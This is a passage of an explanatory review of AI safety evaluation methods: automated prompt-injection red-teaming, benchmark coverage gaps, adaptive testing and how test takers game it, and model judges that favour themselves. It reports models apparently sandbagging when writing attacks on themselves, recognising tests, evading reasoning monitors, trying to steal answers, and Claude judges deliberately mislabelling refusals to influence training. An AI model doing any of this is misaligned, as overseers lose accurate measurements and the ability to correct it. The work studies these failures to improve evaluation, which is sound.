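| Critic | Proposer | Success, all attacks | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
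| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The target was the better critic because its session still contained what it had seen, done and reasoned. An agent may fail to follow a planted instruction because it recognised the attack or because a tool returned an error, and its final answer can look the same in both cases. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the target's session, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often.

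The target was a much worse proposer. Its refusal rate rose from 13.9% of tasks when it only had to criticise to 47.8% when it also had to write the next attack. Refusals explain only part of the difference. GPT-5.1, running in OpenAI's agent software, refused only 3.6% of the time as its own proposer, but the success rate of direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Its proposals were apparently weaker than those it wrote in a separate session. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging (performing below one's ability), but they don't claim to know the motive.

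This is the most direct evidence here about letting a system choose its own tests. A developer who let the target propose the attacks would have recorded a success rate 17 points lower, and the model would have looked safer while being just as easy to attack. The target may have been protecting its score, but safety training could also explain the result, because it teaches models not to write attacks and the target's session may have made the harmful purpose more obvious. Asking the same session to write attacks on an unrelated model would help separate these explanations. If it were just as reluctant, self-protection would be an unlikely cause.

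The effect was smaller in a newer model. When GPT-5.5 was its own critic, having it also make the proposals in its own session lowered the success of direct attacks from 63.0% to 59.3% in one agent framework and from 64.7% to 62.3% in another. For indirect attacks, success fell by 6.6 and 10.6 points. Attacks still succeeded most often when the target was only the critic. But in three of these four comparisons, letting the target fill both roles worked better than keeping it out of both, the reverse of the main result. Kang and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smallest differences could be chance.

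Training might make models propose inputs that expose failures more readily. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest rewarding a model for writing inputs that make it break a given rule, then using those inputs to train it to follow the rule, but they report no results. A model that is both attacker and target could also increase its reward by becoming easier to break, so a developer would at least have to keep a fixed copy as the target while the attacker trains.

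### Neither a failure rate nor a clean bill of health

In tests by Perez and colleagues, the same chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of one generator's questions and to over 40% of another's, so the difference came entirely from the questions. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users would get an offensive reply, because their questions differ from those of both generators. Reweighting the results to match users' questions would not reliably correct this, because a generator that has narrowed to one type of question produces very few of the others.

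The measured failure rate also depends on the number of attempts, because some studies count a scenario as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the measured rate is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. This rate is useful for judging the danger from a determined attacker, who can also keep trying, but it would greatly exaggerate the danger from a single careless email.

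A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. A failure rate above 1% would be unlikely if 300 cases drawn at random from real use produced no failures. When a generator finds none, the target may be safe, but the generator may also be weak or have refused to write good attacks, as Kang and colleagues' targets often did. The judge could also have missed a whole class of failure. Perez and colleagues present their method as one tool among many and warn that it cannot find every oversight.

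### Measuring what a benchmark leaves out

Coverage is more useful to measure than the number of failures, but nobody has a complete list of failures to compare with. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure it indirectly in *Who Tests the Testers?*. They use a language model to turn the cases in an existing safety benchmark into rules about what an agent must or must not do, and keep a small set of these rules that prevents every failure in the benchmark. They then add the set to the agent's instructions and give it new test cases. Any case that still leads to unsafe behaviour counts as one the benchmark does not cover.

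The generator first lists sequences of actions an agent could take with its tools, and where each could go wrong. It then fills in different circumstances and users, most of whom have no bad intentions. In one case, an agent replied to the right email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different email thread. Rules drawn from the benchmark did not prevent this mistake.

Chen and colleagues report that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour was still not covered across three benchmarks. For one agent that handled health tasks, 69.6% of their test cases were still unsafe with all the rules in place. The figure was 20.2% when a model wrote test cases without first listing sequences of actions, so a weaker generator would have made the same benchmark look much more complete.

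The uncovered share also depends on the agent. On five groups of tasks from one benchmark, it was 6.6–13.4% for GPT-5 but 27.8–46.4% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low figures partly to its ability to apply the rules to new situations. The measure therefore reflects both gaps in the benchmark and weaknesses in the agent, so it is most useful for comparing generators or benchmarks with the same agent.

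As the generator produced more cases, the share of failures uncovered rose and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues do not take this as proof that the search was complete, since there is no limit to the possible unsafe situations. The curve could have flattened because few kinds of failure remain to be found, or equally because this generator can't produce new kinds of cases.

### Harms missing from the list

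All these searches start from someone's idea of what counts as harm. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the situations a test's designers had in mind and those that arise in use. A more powerful search covers the designers' list more thoroughly but does not reveal that the list is incomplete.

Gaikwad compares this to older mistakes in other fields. Cryptographers spent years proving that the mathematics of their systems was secure, but a 1993 survey found that almost all fraud at cash machines exploited faulty implementation and human procedures. Makers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. The devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In both cases the tests were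 sound for what they covered, and more of the same tests would not have exposed the problem.

Gaikwad looked for such a gap in a language model by giving Llama-3.1-8B requests from a standard English safety benchmark, along with machine translations of them into five languages. The model gave no unsafe replies to the 75 English requests, but it gave 35 to the 375 translated ones (9.3%), with at least five in each language.

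The size of this difference is uncertain. The 375 requests are the same 75 translated five times, so they carry less information than 375 separate ones. A small model judged the replies, and no native speaker checked them. The experiment also used the benchmark's list of harms, so it shows that the benchmark was missing languages but doesn't show that any kinds of harm were missing. Gaikwad's broader claim, that automated search rarely discovers a missing category, rests mainly on other studies and the historical examples.

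Gaikwad accepts that automated search finds more than people do within the harms it is set to look for. GPT-Red, for example, scored 84% against 13% for people, in scenarios it had not trained on. Automated search may therefore be less confined to its original list than Gaikwad claims. Gaikwad says the claim would be refuted if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as people from those cultures do.

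For now, developers use both automated search and human testers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for ways around the model's safeguards, and had experts and outside testers look for gaps. Gaikwad recommends reporting two results separately: how well a search covers its list of harms, and how quickly people add new kinds of harm to that list. Once someone has extended the list, automated testing of the additions takes little computation. A person had to think of including Yoruba in Gaikwad's experiment, but the whole experiment took only about two hours on an ordinary computer.

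## Adaptive tests and the test takers who exploit them

Like failure rates from automated red-teaming, raw scores are hard to compare when the questions change to suit the test taker. Two people who each get half their questions right may have faced questions of very different difficulty. Designers of adaptive tests solve this by measuring each question's difficulty in advance and accounting for it in the score. The resulting tests are much shorter, for people and now for language models. But each answer also affects which question comes next, which gives test takers some control over the test, and people found ways to use that control long before anyone tested a language model.

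### How much one answer reveals

Item response theory, the statistical basis of most adaptive tests, puts test takers and questions on the same scale. If θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

This is the same formula as for the fallible professors, with ability and difficulty replacing the values of two papers. Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty, b, has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. To estimate a and b, test designers first give the questions to a large group of test takers.

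The information that an answer provides about ability is

$$I=a^2\,p(1-p),$$

which contains the same p(1−p) that Rutherford and colleagues used to choose mazes. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For questions with a = 1.5, on a scale where abilities typically have a standard deviation of 1, this gives the following figures.

| Question | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Standard error after 20 such questions |
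|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the test taker's ability | 50% | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| One unit too easy | 82% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Two units too easy | 95% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Three units too easy | 99% | 0.02 | 1.43 |

A test would need about 110 questions that are two units too easy to match the precision of 20 well-matched ones. In this model, questions that are too hard are just as uninformative.

An adaptive test therefore repeatedly selects the unused question that is most informative at the current ability estimate, scores the answer, and updates the estimate. It stops when the estimate's standard error is small enough or it reaches a maximum length. Linacre (2000), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, gives the example of a child whose ability is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The child passes questions of difficulty 30 and 40, fails one at 50, then passes at 45, 48 and 52, fails at 54 and 51, and passes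 at 49. By then the estimate is close to 50.

An adaptive test resembles the binary search for a cut-off, but the answer to a question matched to the test taker's ability is as unpredictable as a coin flip. The test therefore needs dozens of questions, while a noiseless search needs about ten.

### A few dozen questions instead of thousands

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of more than 3,000 language models to calibrate the questions in five benchmarks. On one of them, HellaSwag, the adaptive test used an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions. Its ability estimates differed from the full test's by an average of 0.16, on a scale where the models ranged from about −3 to 3.

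Most of this saving did not require an adaptive test. With 100 random questions, the average error was 0.24. When Li and colleagues converted the estimates back into the percentage of correct answers, they were off by 2.0 percentage points with 41 adaptive questions and by 2.4 with 100 random ones. Random selection therefore removed 98% of the questions with little loss of accuracy, and adaptive selection removed more than half of the rest.

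In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models with a confidential set of 2,815 questions from a Chinese medical exam. The adaptive test took an average of 37 questions and about 8 minutes per model, compared with nearly 7 hours for the full set, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with the full results. The reduction was smaller relative to random selection. In simulations at a fixed level of precision, the adaptive test needed 58 questions and random selection needed 89.

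Zheng and colleagues also report that the short test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full one. This is surprising because a dozen pairs of neighbouring models differed by 0.01 or less on the full test, while the short test's typical error was 0.15. If errors of that size were independent, each of these pairs would swap places nearly half the time. A repeat of the study probably wouldn't produce another perfect ranking.

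The number of questions also varied, from 23 for some mid-range models to 73 for the strongest, OpenAI's o1. The question set was calibrated for medical students. Its hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44 and most were close to 0, while o1's ability was 2.25, so almost every question was about two units too easy for o1.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, separated the effect of choosing questions from the effect of accounting for their difficulty. They tested six models at many stages of training and checked how well each score predicted a model's rank on a different test of the same skill. The table shows the average error in rank, so lower is better.

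| Questions and scoring | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, item response theory | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, item response theory | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Ten adaptive questions predicted ranks almost as well as 500 random ones scored in the usual way. With ten questions, better scoring improved the predictions more than better selection did, and with 500 questions, selection made almost no difference. But selection made scores much steadier from one stage of training to the next, which better scoring alone did not reliably do.

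Adaptive selection also reduces the number of mislabelled questions in a test. If a question's answer key is wrong, strong models do no better on it than weak ones, so its discrimination is low and the test avoids it. Random samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive test.

These savings require calibrating the test first. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended adaptive testing to tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. Its method stops once it can tell neighbouring models apart, which took about 2% of the questions. But the savings outweigh the work of calibration only after about 70 evaluations on the same dataset.

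Calibration also goes out of date. When Li and colleagues calibrated one benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error rose from 0.08 to 0.13. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no model in the calibration group could answer all get the same maximum difficulty rating. A stronger new model soon reaches these questions, but their ratings don't show which are harder. Adaptive testing may therefore work least well for the newest models, which are often the ones people most want to measure.

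### Six questions for 314 kinds of risk

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Hofmann and colleagues' method to six safety benchmarks. They measured how closely a short test's ranking of ten models not used for calibration agreed with the full benchmark's ranking. An agreement of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order. The table gives the shortest length they tried at which the adaptive method reached 0.90, except for SafetyBench, where it never did.

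| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions used | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Adaptive selection clearly helped on three benchmarks and slightly on a fourth. Random questions worked as well on HarmBench and much better in longer tests on SafetyBench. One possible reason is that only 19 models were available to calibrate the 11,435 SafetyBench questions. With so few models, some questions will seem to have high discrimination by luck, and the selection rule favors those questions.

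Ranking models well is also not enough to show that they are safe. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, so a test with six questions leaves at least 300 of them untested. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests for harmful help and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. A question that every calibration model handled safely has almost no value for ranking, but a new model might be the first to fail it, and leaving the question out to shorten the test could miss that failure.

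### Two hundred questions from memory

In November 1993 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, introduced an adaptive version of the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. According to Judge Motz's court opinion in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (1997), the adaptive version was about half as long as the paper one. Students could also choose the day they took it, because in theory no two students would get the same questions.

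ETS used a single pool of questions for almost a year before replacing it with another. In late 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 employees to take the exam and remember what they could. Kaplan compiled their reports into a list of about 200 questions. It estimated that its staff had collected 70–80% of the questions on the test, according to *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

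Kaplan gave the list to ETS, which suspended the exam for a week, offered it on fewer days and began to rotate several question pools. ETS also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. Viadero (1998) reported in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* that Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to copy ETS questions again. Kaplan had a commercial interest in discrediting the new exam, and nobody showed that real applicants had cheated in this way. But the weakness was real. According to *ETS and Test Cheating*, by the advocacy group FairTest, two ETS test developers had warned in writing a year before the launch that groups might memorise parts of the pool and combine them.

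Known answers can do more damage in an adaptive test than in a fixed one. Suppose a student knows the answers to 20% of the questions at every level of difficulty. The test settles where the student gets half the questions right, which happens when

$$0.2+0.8\,p=0.5,$$

so p is 0.375. With a = 1.5, the estimate ends up 0.34 units above the student's true ability. If the student knows half the answers, there is no such point. The student gets more than half right at every level, and the test keeps getting harder until it runs out of questions. On a fixed test matched to the student's ability, the same knowledge would raise the estimate by only about 0.7 units.

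The selection rule makes the problem worse by repeatedly selecting the same few informative questions. Li and colleagues therefore pick at random from the five most informative ones. With this precaution, no more than 12% of models saw the same question on average, and any two tests shared 11–23% of their questions. Larger pools also help, but test takers still have an incentive to collect questions. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* describes a later case involving the business-school exam.

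Language models can memorise a public benchmark without taking it, because its questions may be in their training data, so Zheng and colleagues used a confidential question set. However, secrecy protects a test only if the model cannot steal the answers, as OpenAI's models tried to do in July 2026.

### Failing on purpose to get easier questions

Test takers can also exploit an adaptive test without knowing any answers. *CAT and Test-Wiseness* (1998) describes the temptation to get the first questions wrong on purpose so that the rest are easier. This should not raise their scores if the wrong answers are left unchanged, because easy questions earn less credit and the deliberate mistakes still count.

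A more promising version requires a test that lets people change their answers. The student first answers everything wrong so that the test offers its easiest questions, and then corrects all the answers. The idea is usually credited to the statistician Howard Wainer. In *Some Practical Considerations When Converting to Linearly Administered Test* (1992), Wainer had urged caution because adaptive tests still differed from ordinary ones in subtle ways.

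Suppose this trick gets a student 20 questions that are all two units too easy, with a = 1.5. The student will get about 19 of them right, and the estimate is

$$b+\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}.$$

A perfect result would make this infinite, so suppose the program counts it as half a mistake.

| Correct answers | Chance | Estimate compared with true ability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 0.44 too high |
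| 19 | 38% | 0.04 too low |
| 18 or fewer | 24% | At least 0.54 too low |

The trick mainly makes the score less precise, which is bad for most students but attractive to someone who expects to fail. A student whose ability is 0.4 units below the pass mark passes about 9% of the time by answering 20 well-matched questions honestly, and 38% of the time by using the trick.

Studies of real tests are consistent with this. Gershon and Bergstrom examined the strategy in 1995 under the conditions most favorable to the cheater. The chart in *CAT and Test-Wiseness* shows a maximum score that a cheater can reach and a range in which cheating brings no gain. *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates* (1999) used simulated and live tests and found that the strategy raised some scores and lowered others.

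How easily test takers can exploit an adaptive test also depends on how it treats perfect results. Linacre describes a nursing test that stopped after 15 correct answers in a row and awarded the maximum score. If such a test applied this rule after letting students revise their answers, anyone who could correct their answers to 15 easy questions would get the top score.

Honest revision seems to do little harm. In *The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency*, Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright let 220 students change their answers at the end of an adaptive test, and the ability estimates before and after had a correlation of 0.98. Test takers also gain little from choosing when to stop. *Score Inflation due to Examinee Control of a Stopping Rule* calculated the gain for people who always stopped just before their next mistake, and it averaged only about 0.1 units even with a very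 low minimum test length.

### Choosing the questions openly

Some tests openly give people this control. In 1987 the psychologists Rocklin and O'Donnell introduced self-adapted testing, in which the test taker chooses the difficulty of each question. They hoped it would help people perform better, for example by making them less anxious. If the questions' difficulties are known, item response theory can put the results on a common scale. Wright and Douglas had already produced tables for converting scores on self-chosen parts of a test into ability estimates. But someone who chooses questions that are much too easy still gets an imprecise score, as in the trick with the revised answers.

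Comparing test takers is much harder when they choose between questions of unknown difficulty, such as two essay topics. Suppose the students who choose topic A average 70 points and those who choose topic B average 60. This gap has at least two possible explanations.

| | Marks on A | Marks on B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose A | 70 | Unknown: 60 if B is harder, 70 if the topics are equally hard |
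| Students who chose B | Unknown: 70 if B is harder, 60 if the topics are equally hard | 60 |

Suppose students choose between essay topics A and B, and those who choose B score 10 points lower on average. If the two groups are equally able and B is harder, a fair examiner would add 10 points to every essay on B. If the topics are equally hard and the students who chose B are weaker, the examiner should add nothing. The marks are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Wainer and Thissen discussed this problem in a 1994 review of examinee choice.

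The examiner could find out by making some randomly chosen students write about both topics. As in the test with 10,000 cases, everything that matters must have some chance of being selected. Letting a language model choose its own test questions would create the same problem. If two models both scored 90%, nobody would know which had chosen the harder questions until both had answered some of the same ones.

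### A test taker who may not be trying

All these methods assume that ability stays the same during the test, as Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) state in *AgentCAT*. People don't fully meet this assumption, because they can get tired or learn from earlier questions. A language model that answers each question in a new session does neither, so it fits the assumption better than a person does. An agent that keeps notes between tasks does not have this advantage, because it may improve during the test.

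The methods also assume that the test taker is trying to score well. Graduate school applicants have good reason to, but a language model could benefit from a low score. On the WMDP benchmark, for example, a correct answer counts as unsafe because it shows knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon, so a model that deliberately gave wrong answers would look safer.

To do this selectively, a model would have to recognise that it is being tested, and there is evidence that models increasingly can. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes passages from the system card (a report on safety testing) that OpenAI published for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to these passages, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

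A model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, but if its behaviour differs, its score becomes hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it does not recognise a test and in 2% when it does. If it recognises half of the cases, its measured failure rate is 11%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the rate falls to 3.8%, although the model is no safer in ordinary use. Developers can look for a difference in behaviour by comparing the cases in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with the rest. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the comparison is less useful if the model can hide its reasoning from monitors.

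Deliberate underperformance could also interfere with training, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies whether language models can learn to resist reinforcement learning.

Several checks can reveal inconsistent answers. Linacre's program, for example, marks an answer as "surprisingly" right or wrong if it does not fit the test taker's estimated ability. In one case, a test taker with an estimated ability of 108 fails a question of difficulty 85, which has only about a 9% chance of happening. A single surprising answer proves little, because it can also come from a careless slip, a lucky guess or a badly written question, but a large number of them deserves investigation.

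An adaptive test is poorly suited to this check because it asks so few easy questions. Suppose a model with an ability of 2 deliberately fails 40% of its questions, picked at random. With a = 1.5, the test settles at an estimate of about 0.9, where the model gets half its questions right, just as an honest model of that ability would. If the test adds five questions three units below the estimate, the honest model has a 5% chance of failing at least one, while the underperforming model has a 92% chance. Linacre recommends occasionally including questions far from the estimated level to find gaps in a person's knowledge, and the same precaution would help here.

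Some honest models would also fail this check. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models sometimes solve complex problems but miss basic ones. Testers should therefore first measure how often this happens in models with no reason to hide anything. They can also ask the same question twice in different words, or compare a model's scores on old questions and new ones of the same difficulty. A model that does much better on the old questions has probably seen the answers.

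None of these checks would catch a model that deliberately and consistently answers as a weaker model would, because its answers would fit item response theory perfectly. Discovering the deception would require evidence from outside the test, such as the model solving equally hard problems when it has a reason to succeed.

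## Using a model to build and grade its own safety tests

A model that takes a safety test may also have helped to write, repair or grade it. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 that, under time pressure, it had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the tests that measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

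Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It argued that its current training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and said it had found no evidence of any in this model. The lack of evidence is less reassuring if it came partly from tests that the model helped repair. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* also argues that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined its alignment assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks. That argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, but it gets weaker as models improve.

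The practice has continued. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an unofficial page of notes, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a grader and transcript reviewer in the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used it to attack GPT-5.6.

A model that judges itself or a related model can distort the result through shared blind spots, favouritism or deliberate interference. Suppose a coding agent falsely tells a user that it ran some tests. A judge with the same blind spot misses the false claim. A judge that favours the agent scores it less harshly than it would score an unrelated model for the same claim. A judge that interferes deliberately recognises the false claim but doesn't report it, because of what the score will be used for.

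### An auditor, a target and a judge

Anthropic released Petri, a tool for auditing models, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation to explore, called a seed. One seed in the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is about flattering someone in a manic episode. An auditor model uses this single paragraph to invent the user, write instructions for the model being tested (the target) and conduct the conversation. It also makes up what the target's tools return, such as the contents of an inbox. If the target refuses, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other behaviour, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

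Petri looks for many kinds of behaviour, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model shows a particular one. Models interpret the researcher's description of the behaviour, invent scenarios, act them out with the target, and score each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

These tools can test far more than people could by hand. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. The tests took only a few days to design and generate. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that researchers without such help may be unable to keep up as developers release more models.

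Automation can also make tests more realistic. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), another model checks each of the auditor's messages and flags any that seem implausible for a rewrite. Together with better seeds, this led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. But some targets then missed the opportunities to misbehave, because the auditor had hidden them among ordinary material.

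### Checking the judge against people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.93.

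A high correlation also doesn't rule out leniency. A judge that took two points off every score would still rank the transcripts as people do, but every 7 or 8 would fall below the threshold. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human scorer agreed most consistently on the low and high scores.

They then instructed ten models to show one unusual trait each and hid these instructions from the judge. Bloom clearly distinguished nine of the ten from the original models. The exception was the model told to promote itself, because the original already did so about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect behaviour that a model displays openly, but the test did not include models that hide their traits.

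The choice of auditor matters too, because a good judge can't correct for an auditor that fails to bring out the behaviour. One trait was becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered model scored only about 1 point higher than the original, compared with about 6 points with other auditors.

### Nine judges who make the same mistakes

Using several judges helps less if they share blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the one most of 100 people had chosen. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth about

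$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent ones. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If their errors were independent, the judges would almost never all give the same wrong answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. The questions were not about safety, and people disagree about many of them, so the figures for safety transcripts could be quite different. But the study is a strong reason not to treat a panel's unanimous agreement as proof.

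### Preferring familiar answers

A model's favouritism towards its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

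| Judge | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Places it moved its own answer up, relative to other judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Opus 5 nearly always put itself first, but most other judges also put it first, so its favouritism was much smaller than its win rate suggests. Qwen ranked itself near the bottom, though still slightly higher than other judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the average favouritism, so they were probably responding more to style or content than to names. Length mattered about as much as authorship, since an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so some models may have been right about their own answers and the other judges wrong.

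Models also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four older families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available support, and the other judges gave them 54.4%. Yi judges gave Yi answers 49.7%, and the others gave them 42.1%. The gap is 7.6 points in both cases, although the Yi judges' 49.7% would not suggest bias on its own. The average gap across the four families was 6.7 points, and adjusting for human judgements of quality didn't reduce it.

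Much of this may be a preference for familiar text. Each word fragment was about twice as predictable to judges in their own family's answers as in other answers, and accounting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%. Answer order was a bigger problem, because swapping the answers changed the winner in 55% of cases.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were biased towards themselves, weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against itself.

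Clear criteria do not remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked language models to judge whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When code failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that it would pass if GPT-5 had written it. Its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so this is a large ratio between small error rates. The gap may also reflect repeated mistakes more than favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it again when judging.

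Self-preference also affects scores on HealthBench, an established benchmark that tests medical advice. Pombal and colleagues found that it shifted scores there by up to 10 points, and that GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. The bias was worst when judges compared two answers directly, so Petri and Bloom, which score one transcript at a time, may be less affected.

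Where a model judges an action also affects the rating it gives. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions either in a new session or as a follow-up in the conversation where the action appeared. In a new session, a working software patch outscored a faulty one 99% of the time. When the model rated its patch in the same response that produced it, the figure fell to 89%. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code in its own conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

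The bias was strongest for actions the model had just taken, and weak or absent for actions written by others. A developer who checks a judge only on a fixed set of other people's examples could therefore miss it. Petri avoids the riskiest arrangement by using a separate judge, but an engineer recreates it by asking a coding agent, in the same session, whether its own repair to a test is correct.

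### Changing a label because of its consequences

Researchers have produced deliberate interference in experiments, although it sounds like the least likely fault. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance. Each judge had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant". In the main condition, the judge read that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse.

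| Condition | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label would discourage refusals | 86% | 74% |
| Wrong label would discourage compliance | 17% | 3% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of "non-compliant" | 7% | 7% |
| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4% | 17% |

The transcripts and correct labels were the same throughout, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference between the first two rows. Some judges cited it explicitly, and one wrote that the correct label would be part of "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself". The stricter definition led Mythos Preview to withhold a usable label in most cases, while Opus 4.8 usually gave the correct one. When Claude judges had the option to decline, they mostly did, and none gave the correct label.

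Judges from other developers gave the wrong label much less often in the main condition, between 1% and 14% of the time. This doesn't show that these judges are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important. A judge in ordinary use may also not be told explicitly what its label will do.

They repeated the test with Petri's auditor, which had to label the target at the end of an audit. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs when the correct one would remove the refusals, and in none when the consequence was reversed. Opus 4.6 also helped repair its own evaluations in February. The test does not show that it tampered with them, but it does weaken Anthropic's reassurance. Protecting a refusal to help with surveillance does not seem sinister, so a model can evidently distort a result without having the dangerous,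 coherent goals that Anthropic looked for.

The evidence from real audits is weaker. Lynch and colleagues designed the experiment after noticing that a Sonnet 4.6 judge had mislabelled similar refusals in audit transcripts, but they say only that this mislabelling may have been deliberate.

### Other judges, human readers and older tests

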